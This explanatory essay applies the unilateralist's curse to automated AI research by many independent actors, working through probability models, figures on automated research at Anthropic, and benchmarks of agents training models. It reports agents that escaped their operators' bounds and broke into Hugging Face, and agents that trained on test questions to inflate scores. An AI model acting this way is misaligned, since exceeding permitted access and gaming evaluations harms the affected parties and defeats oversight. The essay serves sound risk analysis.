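# The unilateralist's curse and automated AI research by many independent actors

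## The argument and the ideas it depends on

The unilateralist's curse can arise when any one of many actors can take a step that affects all the others. Somebody takes the step more often than is best, because the actor who most overrates it goes ahead whatever the rest think. Some writers on AI safety see a similar pattern in AI research. Any person or company can now download a capable AI model and set it to work on improving AI systems with no laboratory supervising. If a single such attempt could go badly wrong for the whole world, the least cautious people with the model would in effect decide for everyone, even if most others were careful.

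Worst-actor reasoning means judging a policy by what the least cautious actor with access would do. In the AI case, the policy is usually publishing a model.

### The basic terms

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the publisher cannot monitor or block their use of it, or recall the copies.

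In an automated AI research loop, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) propose, run and judge experiments meant to improve AI systems, then start again from the results. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a small-scale example. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so the comparison between models is more informative than the multiples themselves.

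That loop had a fixed goal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents a more open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

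Recursive self-improvement means AI improving the process that makes AI, so that each generation helps to build a better one. Anthropic uses the term in a strict sense, for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet." A looser sense covers much that already happens. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation of that research. According to the report, some observers see today's uses as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see them as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

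Loss of control, finally, means that AI systems act outside what their operators intend in a way that people cannot readily stop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in persistent networks that are hard to contain. Part of this happened on a small scale in 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work on separate security tests coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents left the bounds their operators had set, but the argument depends on the more serious condition that nobody can readily stop such systems.

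### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true together.

1. Many actors can run automated AI research loops, because capable models are open for download.
2. These actors decide independently. Each follows its own judgement and needs nobody's consent.
3. One bad attempt can harm everyone, wherever in the world it takes place.
4. Nothing outside laboratories reliably stops such an attempt, either before it starts or after it has gone wrong.

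The first two premises determine how many decisions are made, and therefore how likely it is that someone goes ahead. The third means that one actor's mistake affects everyone, and the fourth rules out the obvious remedy. Weakening any one of them would change the conclusion considerably. If a serious loop needs more computing power than all but a few companies own, the first premise applies only to a handful of firms, which a government could plausibly supervise. If others can contain the damage from a failed attempt, the least cautious actor would be a nuisance, perhaps an expensive one, but would not determine everyone else's future.

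The third premise requires more than it seems to. A loop endangers the world only if it works well enough to produce a dangerous system and also goes wrong. An incompetent actor's loop will mostly stall. The argument therefore needs an actor who is both careless enough and competent enough, or a downloaded model so capable that its owner's competence hardly matters.

Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree. "Many" could mean twenty organisations or two million people, and safeguards that stop most attempts may still be worth having if few get through.

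### Where the argument comes from

The name goes back to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), describes twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. One thinks the benefits exceed the costs and releases the aerosols, which lowers the temperature for all twenty.

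In the model, all the actors care only about the common good, and their estimates of the step's value are as likely to be too low as too high. The problem still arises because one favourable estimate is enough for someone to take the step. If the step is bad, each additional actor makes it more likely that somebody will misjudge it and go ahead. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the step, but it exists in a milder form even when somebody can.

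The paper's historical examples vary in strength. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. The four governments thought to know the secret had all kept it. This resembles the open-model case, because the decisive step came from people outside the small group that had held back. But Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication was a mistake, and they treat only the rabbits as a clear failure.

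Two of the model's assumptions fit AI research loops badly. The first is that every actor means well. Some people who download a model may be reckless or malicious, and worst-actor reasoning covers them but the unilateralist's curse does not. The second is that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. A research loop run on isolated machines and supervised by experienced staff is a different undertaking from the same loop on a rented server that nobody checks. The actor who worries least about the danger may also prepare least for it, which makes matters worse than in the model. But a well-prepared team that goes ahead may be right about its own attempt, in which case its willingness to act is not a sign of error.

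In early 2025, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, extended the worry to open-weight models. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* begins with a gap in safety research. Most work on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take at least basic precautions. The post's author had asked several leading researchers in August 2024 why open models did not worry them more. The most common answer was that laboratories would stay well ahead, would encounter any dangerous behaviour first, and would then stop releasing models or be made to stop.

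The post disputes that answer. Secretive companies might not report what they find, and researchers disagree about what would count as serious evidence. Even if one laboratory raised the alarm, others might keep publishing, and one powerful open model gives the public roughly as much access as a dozen would. The curse can therefore operate twice, first among developers deciding whether to release weights and then among the people deciding what to do with them. Once models can act as AI researchers improving their own abilities, the author argues, a single loss of control could be catastrophic for the whole world.

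The author goes further than the 2016 paper on the premise that somebody will try, and expects people to attempt every possible use of AI agents at least once, however destructive. The evidence is ChaosGPT, a project from April 2023 in which an anonymous developer told a primitive agent to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage. The episode is hard to dismiss as evidence of willingness, but it was a deliberate provocation with a weak tool, and it doesn't show how many people would run a serious research loop or how well the loop would work. The author was not calling for regulation of open models at the time and describes open-source software as one of humanity's most valuable public goods. In their replies, readers raised two objections that have persisted. They said that well-controlled AI systems could defend against badly controlled ones, and that downloading a model does not provide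 the computing power to run it at scale.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung refer to the curse by name in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), which discusses competition between the United States and China. They suggest that the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) may be subject to the curse, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". They think catastrophe could occur if an actor with bad intentions gained a decisive advantage, or if a careless actor failed to give the system its intended goals.

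The actors Rendall and colleagues consider are rival developers and states, not users of open-weight models. States and large companies are few and visible, and they can negotiate, so the second premise is weaker for them than for those users. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, which would make the two cases more alike. Their paper supports the general form of the argument but does not test whether a small actor could do the same thing today.

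People who believe the worst actor matters can still favor quite different policies. Anthropic used the same phrase in June 2026 when it warned that a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors" catch up and leave everyone less safe. On this view, careless actors are a reason for careful ones to be wary of stopping alone.

### Research automation inside frontier developers

For most of this history, the first premise described a future possibility. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have since begun to hand over a large part of their own research to AI. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report figures from Anthropic showing that AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI carried out on its own, with people supervising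 only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The 26% comes closer to what a research loop requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports it alongside measures of agent oversight and the allocation of computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator placed each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.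 About 26% of the work reached the level where AI leads and humans supervise. More than 90% was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. IT之家 dates the low starting point, under 1%, to February instead of March. The rise is steep with either date, though it is awkward to rely on a company's model to grade its own contribution.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, provides an outside check in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports its headline result, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The check is limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

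Sceptics doubt that any of this points to runaway progress. In Scientific American's coverage of Anthropic's June publication, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". Participants in CSET's workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. Chan and colleagues take rapid acceleration seriously, but judge that productivity gains so far are smaller than it would require.

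The argument about independent actors also depends on abilities spreading from frontier developers to people with downloaded models. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, by four months according to one estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, so similar abilities should reach outsiders fairly soon. But downloading a model does not give an outsider the developer's staff or computing power. Anthropic's own tests suggest why the staff still matter. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. An outsider without experienced researchers would have to rely on the model for this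 kind of judgement.

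## Why many independent decisions produce too many attempts

Bostrom and colleagues use a short calculation to argue that, in their model of well-meaning actors, having many actors is enough to make a bad attempt likely.

### One step and many estimates

Suppose that any of N actors can take some step, and that everyone gets the result if even one of them does. The step has a true value V to the world, where zero means it is no better or worse than not taking it. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of the other actors' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

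If the step is bad, V is negative, and an actor goes ahead only after overestimating it by more than its distance from zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. One actor's chance of going ahead is then

p = 1 − F(−V).

For the step not to happen, all N actors have to hold back. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and since the errors are independent these probabilities multiply, giving (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is the remainder:

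P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −2. The step is clearly bad, since its harm is twice the standard deviation of the errors. An actor takes it only after overestimating its value by more than two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is 6.7% with three actors and 90% with 100, even though the actors in both groups are equally careful.

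N counts decisions rather than actors. Three actors who each reconsider 33 times, perhaps whenever a better model comes out, make 99 decisions. If the error in each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is again about 90%.

As the number of actors (N) grows, the probability that at least one of them takes the step (P) approaches 1. Bostrom and colleagues prove this in a note to the 2013 working paper and give one exception. If errors have an upper limit, and the step is so bad that even the largest error wouldn't make it look worthwhile, P stays at zero however many actors there are. Normally distributed errors have no such limit. Real errors may well have one when a step is obviously terrible, so the curse is mainly a problem for steps whose badness is open to dispute.

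The paper's own examples use less harmful steps and smaller groups. At V = −1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four actors does is about 50%. Good steps are rarely missed in this model. At V = +2, a step would be missed only if all 100 actors badly underestimated its value.

The chance that somebody acts depends heavily on how widely the estimates vary. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model and argues that the curse is especially strong for small chances of extreme harm, because people have little experience of such harms and so rely on theory and reach very different views. Doubling the standard deviation in the example raises one actor's chance of acting from 2.3% to 16%. With three actors, the chance that at least one acts is then 40%.

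Views about the danger from AI do vary this widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) draws on a survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. At least about one researcher in 20 therefore put the risk at or near zero, and a random group of 50 would very probably include one of them. The survey asked about AI as a whole, and views about a particular research loop might vary more or less than this, because someone could think AI dangerous in general and still consider their own experiment harmless.

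As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to rise further above the true value. The largest overestimate averages 0.85 among three actors and 2.5 among 100. If a step is worth −2, the highest of 100 estimates is therefore typically about +0.5, and one actor with a positive estimate is enough for the step to happen. This effect is easy to miss because large groups are often good at estimating. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if people's errors are independent and each person is right more often than not, the group's collective judgement gets closer to the truth as the group grows.

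Economists call this pattern the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the most optimistic bidder wins, and the winner tends to pay too much. More bidders make the overpayment worse. Bidders want a good deal for themselves, while the actors in the model want the best for everyone, but in both cases the highest estimate determines the outcome.

### How much more caution a larger group needs

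Sensible bidders consider what an item is probably worth if everyone else valued it lower, and so bid less than their own estimate. An actor considering a risky step can reason in the same way. If going ahead would make a difference only because everyone else has decided against it, their decisions are evidence that the actor has overestimated the step's value.

In the example, if each of 100 actors requires an estimate above about 1.2 instead of above zero, the chance that someone takes the bad step falls back to 6.7%, the same as for three actors using the zero threshold. An actor would then have to overestimate the step by 3.2, which happens about seven times in 10,000. The stricter rule prevents very few good steps. If V were +1, each actor's estimate would exceed 1.2 about 42% of the time, so at least one of the 100 would be practically certain to go ahead.

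But the rule works only if nearly everyone follows it. If ten of the 100 still act on any estimate above zero, the chance rises to 25%.

Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the best threshold for actors who do not know in advance whether a step is good or bad. They let V vary from case to case, following a normal distribution centred on zero with the same spread as the errors. The best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The same method gives about 2.5 for 100. To use these thresholds, actors need to know roughly how many others there are and that the others are reasoning the same way. People who download a model have no good way to learn either. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do such calculations, and propose simpler rules under which actors give weight to what others would decide.

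A rule that lets any single actor stop a step has the opposite fault of producing too few attempts. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic member decides. If the signs in the example are reversed, so that a step is worth +2 and each of 100 actors can block it, there is a 90% chance that at least one wrongly does. Requiring everyone's consent before anybody runs a research loop would therefore stop most of the worthwhile loops too. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it has the same problem, because one mistaken refusal would block it.

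### When actors share their errors

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are likely to have overlapping information. People who work on AI read many of the same papers and test results, so they will sometimes make the same mistakes.

Suppose half the variance of each actor's error comes from a source they all share, such as a widely read but misleading safety evaluation, and the other half is independent for each actor. Each actor still goes ahead 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 100 goes ahead falls from 90% to about 38%.

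Shared error moves all the estimates up or down together, so only the private half of the error can make one stand out. The standard deviation of that half is 0.71 instead of 1, so the highest of the 100 estimates now lies about 1.8 above the centre of the group, down from 2.5. With V at −2, the highest estimate is therefore slightly below zero on average, and somebody usually acts only when the shared error is also favourable. If the actors shared all of their error, the 100 would behave like one person and the chance that anyone acts would be 2.3%.

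If 100 actors with independent errors averaged their estimates, the errors would largely cancel, and the group would almost never take a step worth −2. Averaging would not cancel an error that all the actors got from the same flawed report.

Shared error also leaves the expected number of attempts unchanged, at 2.3 among the 100 actors, but it concentrates them in fewer situations. Most situations then produce no attempts and a few produce many at once, whereas independent errors lead to an attempt or two in nearly every such situation. This concentration helps a great deal if a single attempt is enough to do all the damage. It helps much less if each attempt carries a small risk of its own, because the total risk then depends mostly on how many attempts there are.

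AI systems may be making people's errors more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three overestimated how often the events would happen, so asking a second model would have done little to correct the first. If 100 actors' errors were as closely correlated as these models', the chance that somebody takes the step worth −2 would be about 19%. At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, it would be about 65%. Errors on forecasting questions are only a rough guide to errors about the value of a risky experiment, and the models are no longer recent.

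This matters only if people absorb the models' errors, and Spiro found no sign that they had. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than one would expect from forecasters learning the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and the participants were skilled forecasters, who had less reason than most people to defer to a machine.

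The effect on decisions is clearer when models make them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If firms ranked applicants independently, the chance that all 20 would turn down a given applicant would be 0.3%. When each firm used a language model picked at random, all 20 turned down about 20% of applicants. In terms of the formula for P, with an interview in place of a risky step, the chance of at least one yes was about 80%, compared with 99.7% under independence. Some of the agreement is presumably justified, since some applicants are weaker than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. More accurate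 models made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

Many actors who ask a model whether an experiment is safe might therefore get similar advice. When Kauk asked 241 models about the broader risk of extinction, 90% of them gave an estimate between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks these answers probably echo published human estimates. Such agreement would make a lone optimist less likely, but if the advice was bad, all the actors who took it would be wrong at once.

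### Error, values and malice

People call an actor "reckless" for at least three reasons. The actor may have misjudged the danger, judged it correctly and accepted it, or wanted the harm. The unilateralist's curse, as originally described, concerns only honest misjudgement.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is a fairly clear example of someone acting on his own judgment for the common good. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which led to Britain's own project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak.

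Other actors may agree with everyone about the facts and still go ahead. A company might count its own profits and leave out risks that fall on others. A patient group might accept a serious risk to everyone for an earlier cure. In the model, such an actor has a lower threshold. An actor with a threshold of −2 will take any step whose estimated harm is no greater than 2. If a step's true value is −2, this actor goes ahead half the time. Even if the other 99 all adopt the strict threshold of 1.2, the chance that somebody acts is 53%.

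A malicious actor reverses the rule and acts when the step looks harmful. The developer of ChaosGPT would be an example if the instruction to destroy humanity was sincere. The practical difference between the three motives is clearest when everyone gets better information:

| Motive | The actor goes ahead if the estimate is | Chance of taking a step worth −2 | Chance if errors are half as large |
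|---|---|---|---|
| Honest concern for everyone | above 0 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Different values or more tolerance of risk | above −2 | 50% | 50% |
| Malice | below 0 | 97.7% | over 99.99% |

Good evidence that some kind of research loop is dangerous would prevent almost all honest mistakes. Even with 100 honest actors, the chance that at least one acts would drop from 90% to 0.3%. But it would not change the risk-tolerant actor's decision, and it would help a malicious actor choose a method. Advice to defer to the group has a similar limit, because only actors who care about the common good have a reason to follow it.

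If everyone who works on AI is too optimistic about it, even a single actor may be likely to take a bad step. Bostrom and colleagues treat this group-wide bias as unrelated to the curse. General pessimism can partly offset the curse, though they think such cases may be rare.

Little is known about how common each motive is among people with downloaded models. Kauk asked the models which of four causes was most likely to lead to an AI catastrophe: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures within organisations, or the difficulty of controlling the AI itself. They chose the difficulty of control in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. These answers show what models tend to write and are only weak evidence about people's motives.

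In one economic model, the most extreme actor determines the outcome even though nobody makes an error. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) also considers countries that might cool the planet with reflective particles. Many environmental problems suffer from free riders, who enjoy a shared benefit and leave others to pay for it. The particles, by contrast, would cost perhaps eight billion dollars a year, little enough for a medium-sized economy to pay for the whole world's cooling. Weitzman calls this the "free-driver" problem. In the model, each country prefers some level of cooling and can add particles at no cost to itself, but nobody can remove them. The total therefore rises to the level preferred by the country that wants the most cooling.

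Five countries of equal population might prefer cooling levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. If each acts alone, the result is 10, which is too much for four of the five. In Weitzman's model, a country's loss grows steadily with the distance between the actual level and its preferred one, and too much cooling does more harm than too little. If it does three times as much harm, as Weitzman suggests, the total loss is smallest at a level of 1. Voting can produce this level if any increase needs three quarters of the votes and a decrease needs only a quarter. Four of the five countries would support going from 0 to 1, but only three would support going on to 2.

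More information would not help here, because the country that wants 10 is not mistaken about its preference. The AI equivalent would be a developer who understands the risk of a research loop as well as anyone but accepts more of it. Both of Weitzman's assumptions matter, however. A country that had to pay heavily would stop sooner, and if others could freely undo the cooling, the outcome would not settle. Research loops need costly computing power, and other actors may be able to contain some of the damage, so the most willing AI developer has less control over the outcome than the country that wants the most cooling in Weitzman's model.

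### From attempts to disasters

A 90% chance that somebody makes an attempt is a long way from a 90% chance of catastrophe. Let q be the chance that a single attempt ends in one. If k attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q at 0.1%, this comes to 63% for 1,000 attempts and 9.5% for 100. With q at 0.001%, it is 1% for 1,000 attempts.

Combining the two calculations gives a less alarming result than the first one alone. In the original example with independent errors, 100 actors make an average of 2.3 attempts in total. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is about 0.2%. Raising that chance to 63% would take 1,000 attempts, or about 44,000 such actors. Open-weight models could have that many users, but most users never try to build a self-improving system.

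Critics of dangerous virus research have applied the same formula to accident data. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, start from four undetected or unreported infections of workers in American laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, they calculate an 18% chance that at least one infected worker carries a virus out. They separately estimate a 1% to 30% chance that such a worker starts a pandemic.

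Klotz and Sylvester's worst case uses a higher escape rate, 2.4% a year, from a government assessment of a planned facility. At that rate, at least one escape is 91% likely. They multiply this by a 30% chance that an escape starts a pandemic and get a 27% chance of a pandemic. But this calculation counts only one escape, and the expected number is 2.4. If each escape has its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic is 51%.

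People disagree much more about the value of q than about the arithmetic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, reports two estimates that both start from data on past laboratory infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year. Fouchier, who ran some of the disputed experiments, allowed for the special precautions in his own work and concluded that a pandemic would happen once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, even though the field has decades of accident records. Nobody has a comparable record for AI research loops, so a q of 0.1% is only an illustration.

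q also depends on what happens after something goes wrong. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated the spread of a virus like the one that causes Covid-19 from a single laboratory worker who was already infected, in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations led to an outbreak of 50 or more people. A fairly cheap routine of weekly tests that caught most infections, followed by isolation within about a day, cut this to 20%.

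Armstrong argued more broadly in 2016 that society can tolerate a good deal of individual overconfidence when it has filters that catch mistakes later. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later testing exists to catch harmful drugs. Armstrong thought future AI lacked such filters because it is new and poorly regulated and carries a small chance of extreme harm. The fourth premise of the argument about independent actors, that nothing outside laboratories reliably stops a bad attempt, is much the same claim.

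If small actors cannot build anything dangerous, then q is zero for them and their attempts add no risk, however many they make. Suppose small actors make 990 harmless attempts, and well-equipped actors make ten that each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 1%, the same as it would be without the 990. Whether q is above zero for a small actor depends largely on whether its loop could accelerate.

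The formula also overstates the danger when attempts share a cause of failure, as they might if 1,000 people all run the same downloaded model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw which gives every attempt a 1% risk of catastrophe, and that otherwise there is no danger. The average risk per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 attempts is now 10% instead of 63%, and it would stay at 10% with 10,000 attempts. Finding the flaw before publishing the model would therefore reduce the risk much more than cutting the number of users from 10,000 to 1,000. After 500 attempts without a catastrophe, the chance that the flaw exists would have fallen from 10% to below 0.1%. Those 500 attempts would be much weaker evidence that a more capable model was safe, because it might have flaws that the old one lacked.

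## What a research loop needs and who can run one

A research loop can be small enough to run overnight on one chip. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published such a loop, and thousands of people copied it.

### One cycle, step by step

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an AI agent a working program that trains a small language model. The agent tries to improve the program while its owner sleeps. One cycle goes like this:

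1. Choose a goal that a number can express. Here the goal is a model that predicts unseen text as well as possible after five minutes of training.
2. Propose a change, such as a different network shape or learning schedule.
3. Edit the code. The agent may alter only one file, which holds the model and its training procedure.
4. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
5. Score it on text it has not seen.
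6. Keep the change if the score improved, discard it if not, and return to step 2.

The score is called bits per byte. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the successive pieces of a text that is B bytes long, then

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ pᵢ.

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every piece with certainty would score zero. The formula divides by bytes, so the agent can change how the model splits text into pieces without distorting the comparison.

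The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. Its owner writes a short file of instructions in plain English, turns off the agent's requests for permission and leaves it running. The loop needs one Nvidia GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing). Karpathy tested it on an H100, a data-centre chip, and points people with ordinary laptops to adapted versions.

The results are known mostly second-hand. According to vibecodehq, a website about coding with AI, Karpathy left the loop running for about 48 hours and the agent found about 20 changes that improved the score. All of them also helped on a model with twice as many layers. At 12 experiments an hour, about one in 30 succeeded.

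VentureBeat describes the project as a 630-line script under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. GitHub users had made 12,439 copies by 10 June 2026, according to legost.in's *autoresearch*. Copying a project on GitHub takes one click, so this figure is a better measure of interest than of use.

Tuning a small model takes far less computation than building a successor to a frontier one. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a five-minute run on one uses at most about 3 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or some 20 million times as many. Improvements found at a tiny scale sometimes carry over to a larger one, but somebody has to pay to test them there.

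Karpathy's loop isn't recursive either. The agent is a large model such as Claude, and the model it improves is far too small to do the agent's job, so the agent gets no better at research however many cycles it completes.

### What published weights supply

A research loop needs a model to act as the researcher, a harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and a cycle of tasks), computing power, data and a reliable way to score results. Published weights supply the researcher model and can also supply the model to be improved.

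A closed model can also do the researcher's job. In his instructions, Karpathy suggests using Claude or OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Many people can afford either, but the developers of both can cut off a customer's access.

Harnesses are often free, but the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can train other models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's harness.

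The owner of a loop pays for computing power both to train the model under study and to run the agent. Small-scale training can be cheap. Rank and colleagues put the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. A strong agent is harder to host. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier agents as having more than 700 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model would not fit in the memory of eight 80-gigabyte H100s. People without a large enough server can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, but they then depend on a supplier that could refuse them.

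Public data is enough for small jobs, and the agents that Rank and colleagues tested found their own training data on the web. A good way to score results can be harder to find. Bits per byte is quick to compute and hard to dispute, but no single number captures whether one general-purpose assistant is better than another. Agents also exploit weak scoring methods, and Rank and colleagues caught several training their models on the test questions.

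### How well agents can train other models

PostTrainBench covers more of real AI research than Karpathy's loop does. Developers first train a base model to predict enormous amounts of text, then turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. The benchmark measures how much of post-training an agent can do alone.

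The full benchmark pairs each of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, coding, software tool use, creative writing and health advice. For each combination, an agent gets ten hours on one H100, internet access and no starter code. A separate AI model checks the work for cheating, and a run that fails gets the untrained model's score.

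Rank and colleagues average the results with weights that favour the harder tests. Before scaling, the weight of test i is

wᵢ = 1 / (official score − base score),

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's own developer post-trained. On a set of competition mathematics problems, official post-training raised scores by 27.5 percentage points. On the tool-use test it raised them by 83.5 points. A point gained in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much.

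The untrained base models average 7.5%. The official versions average 51.1%, which serves as the human baseline. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. The best open-weight agent, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), reached 13.9%, and M2.5 from MiniMax, also a Chinese company, reached 9.5%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%.

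In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short computer programs. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out after almost six hours with 38% of the training done. The agent then cut the set to 20,000 examples and fixed a problem with a missing file, and Gemma scored 28.7%. After the agent trained it again on 30,000 examples, Gemma scored 37.3%, up from zero at the start. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 for the GPU.

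The agents' scores are not directly comparable with the human baseline. The official teams used thousands of GPU-hours and had to build one general-purpose model, while an agent has ten hours but trains a separate specialist for each test. One agent's version of Gemma scored 89% on the tool-use test, compared with 67% for Google's version, but would probably be a worse assistant. Rank and colleagues also expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because base models lose many points by answering in the wrong format. Going much further would require more advanced methods, such as learning from a stronger model.

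Scores passed 30% within months. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports on Locus, a research harness from the start-up Intology. Locus scored 44.7% in August 2026 using the closed model Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without a special harness. The benchmark's creators verified the Locus result.

Intology also built a longer version of the test, in which Locus used over 4,000 H100-hours and scored 51.6%. That beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the four models, which Gao and colleagues list at 49.4%. The standard benchmark allows 280 GPU-hours for all 28 combinations. At the rental prices above, 4,000 hours would cost $10,000 to $12,000. With the longer test's extra time, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 42.7%, close behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 44.3%.

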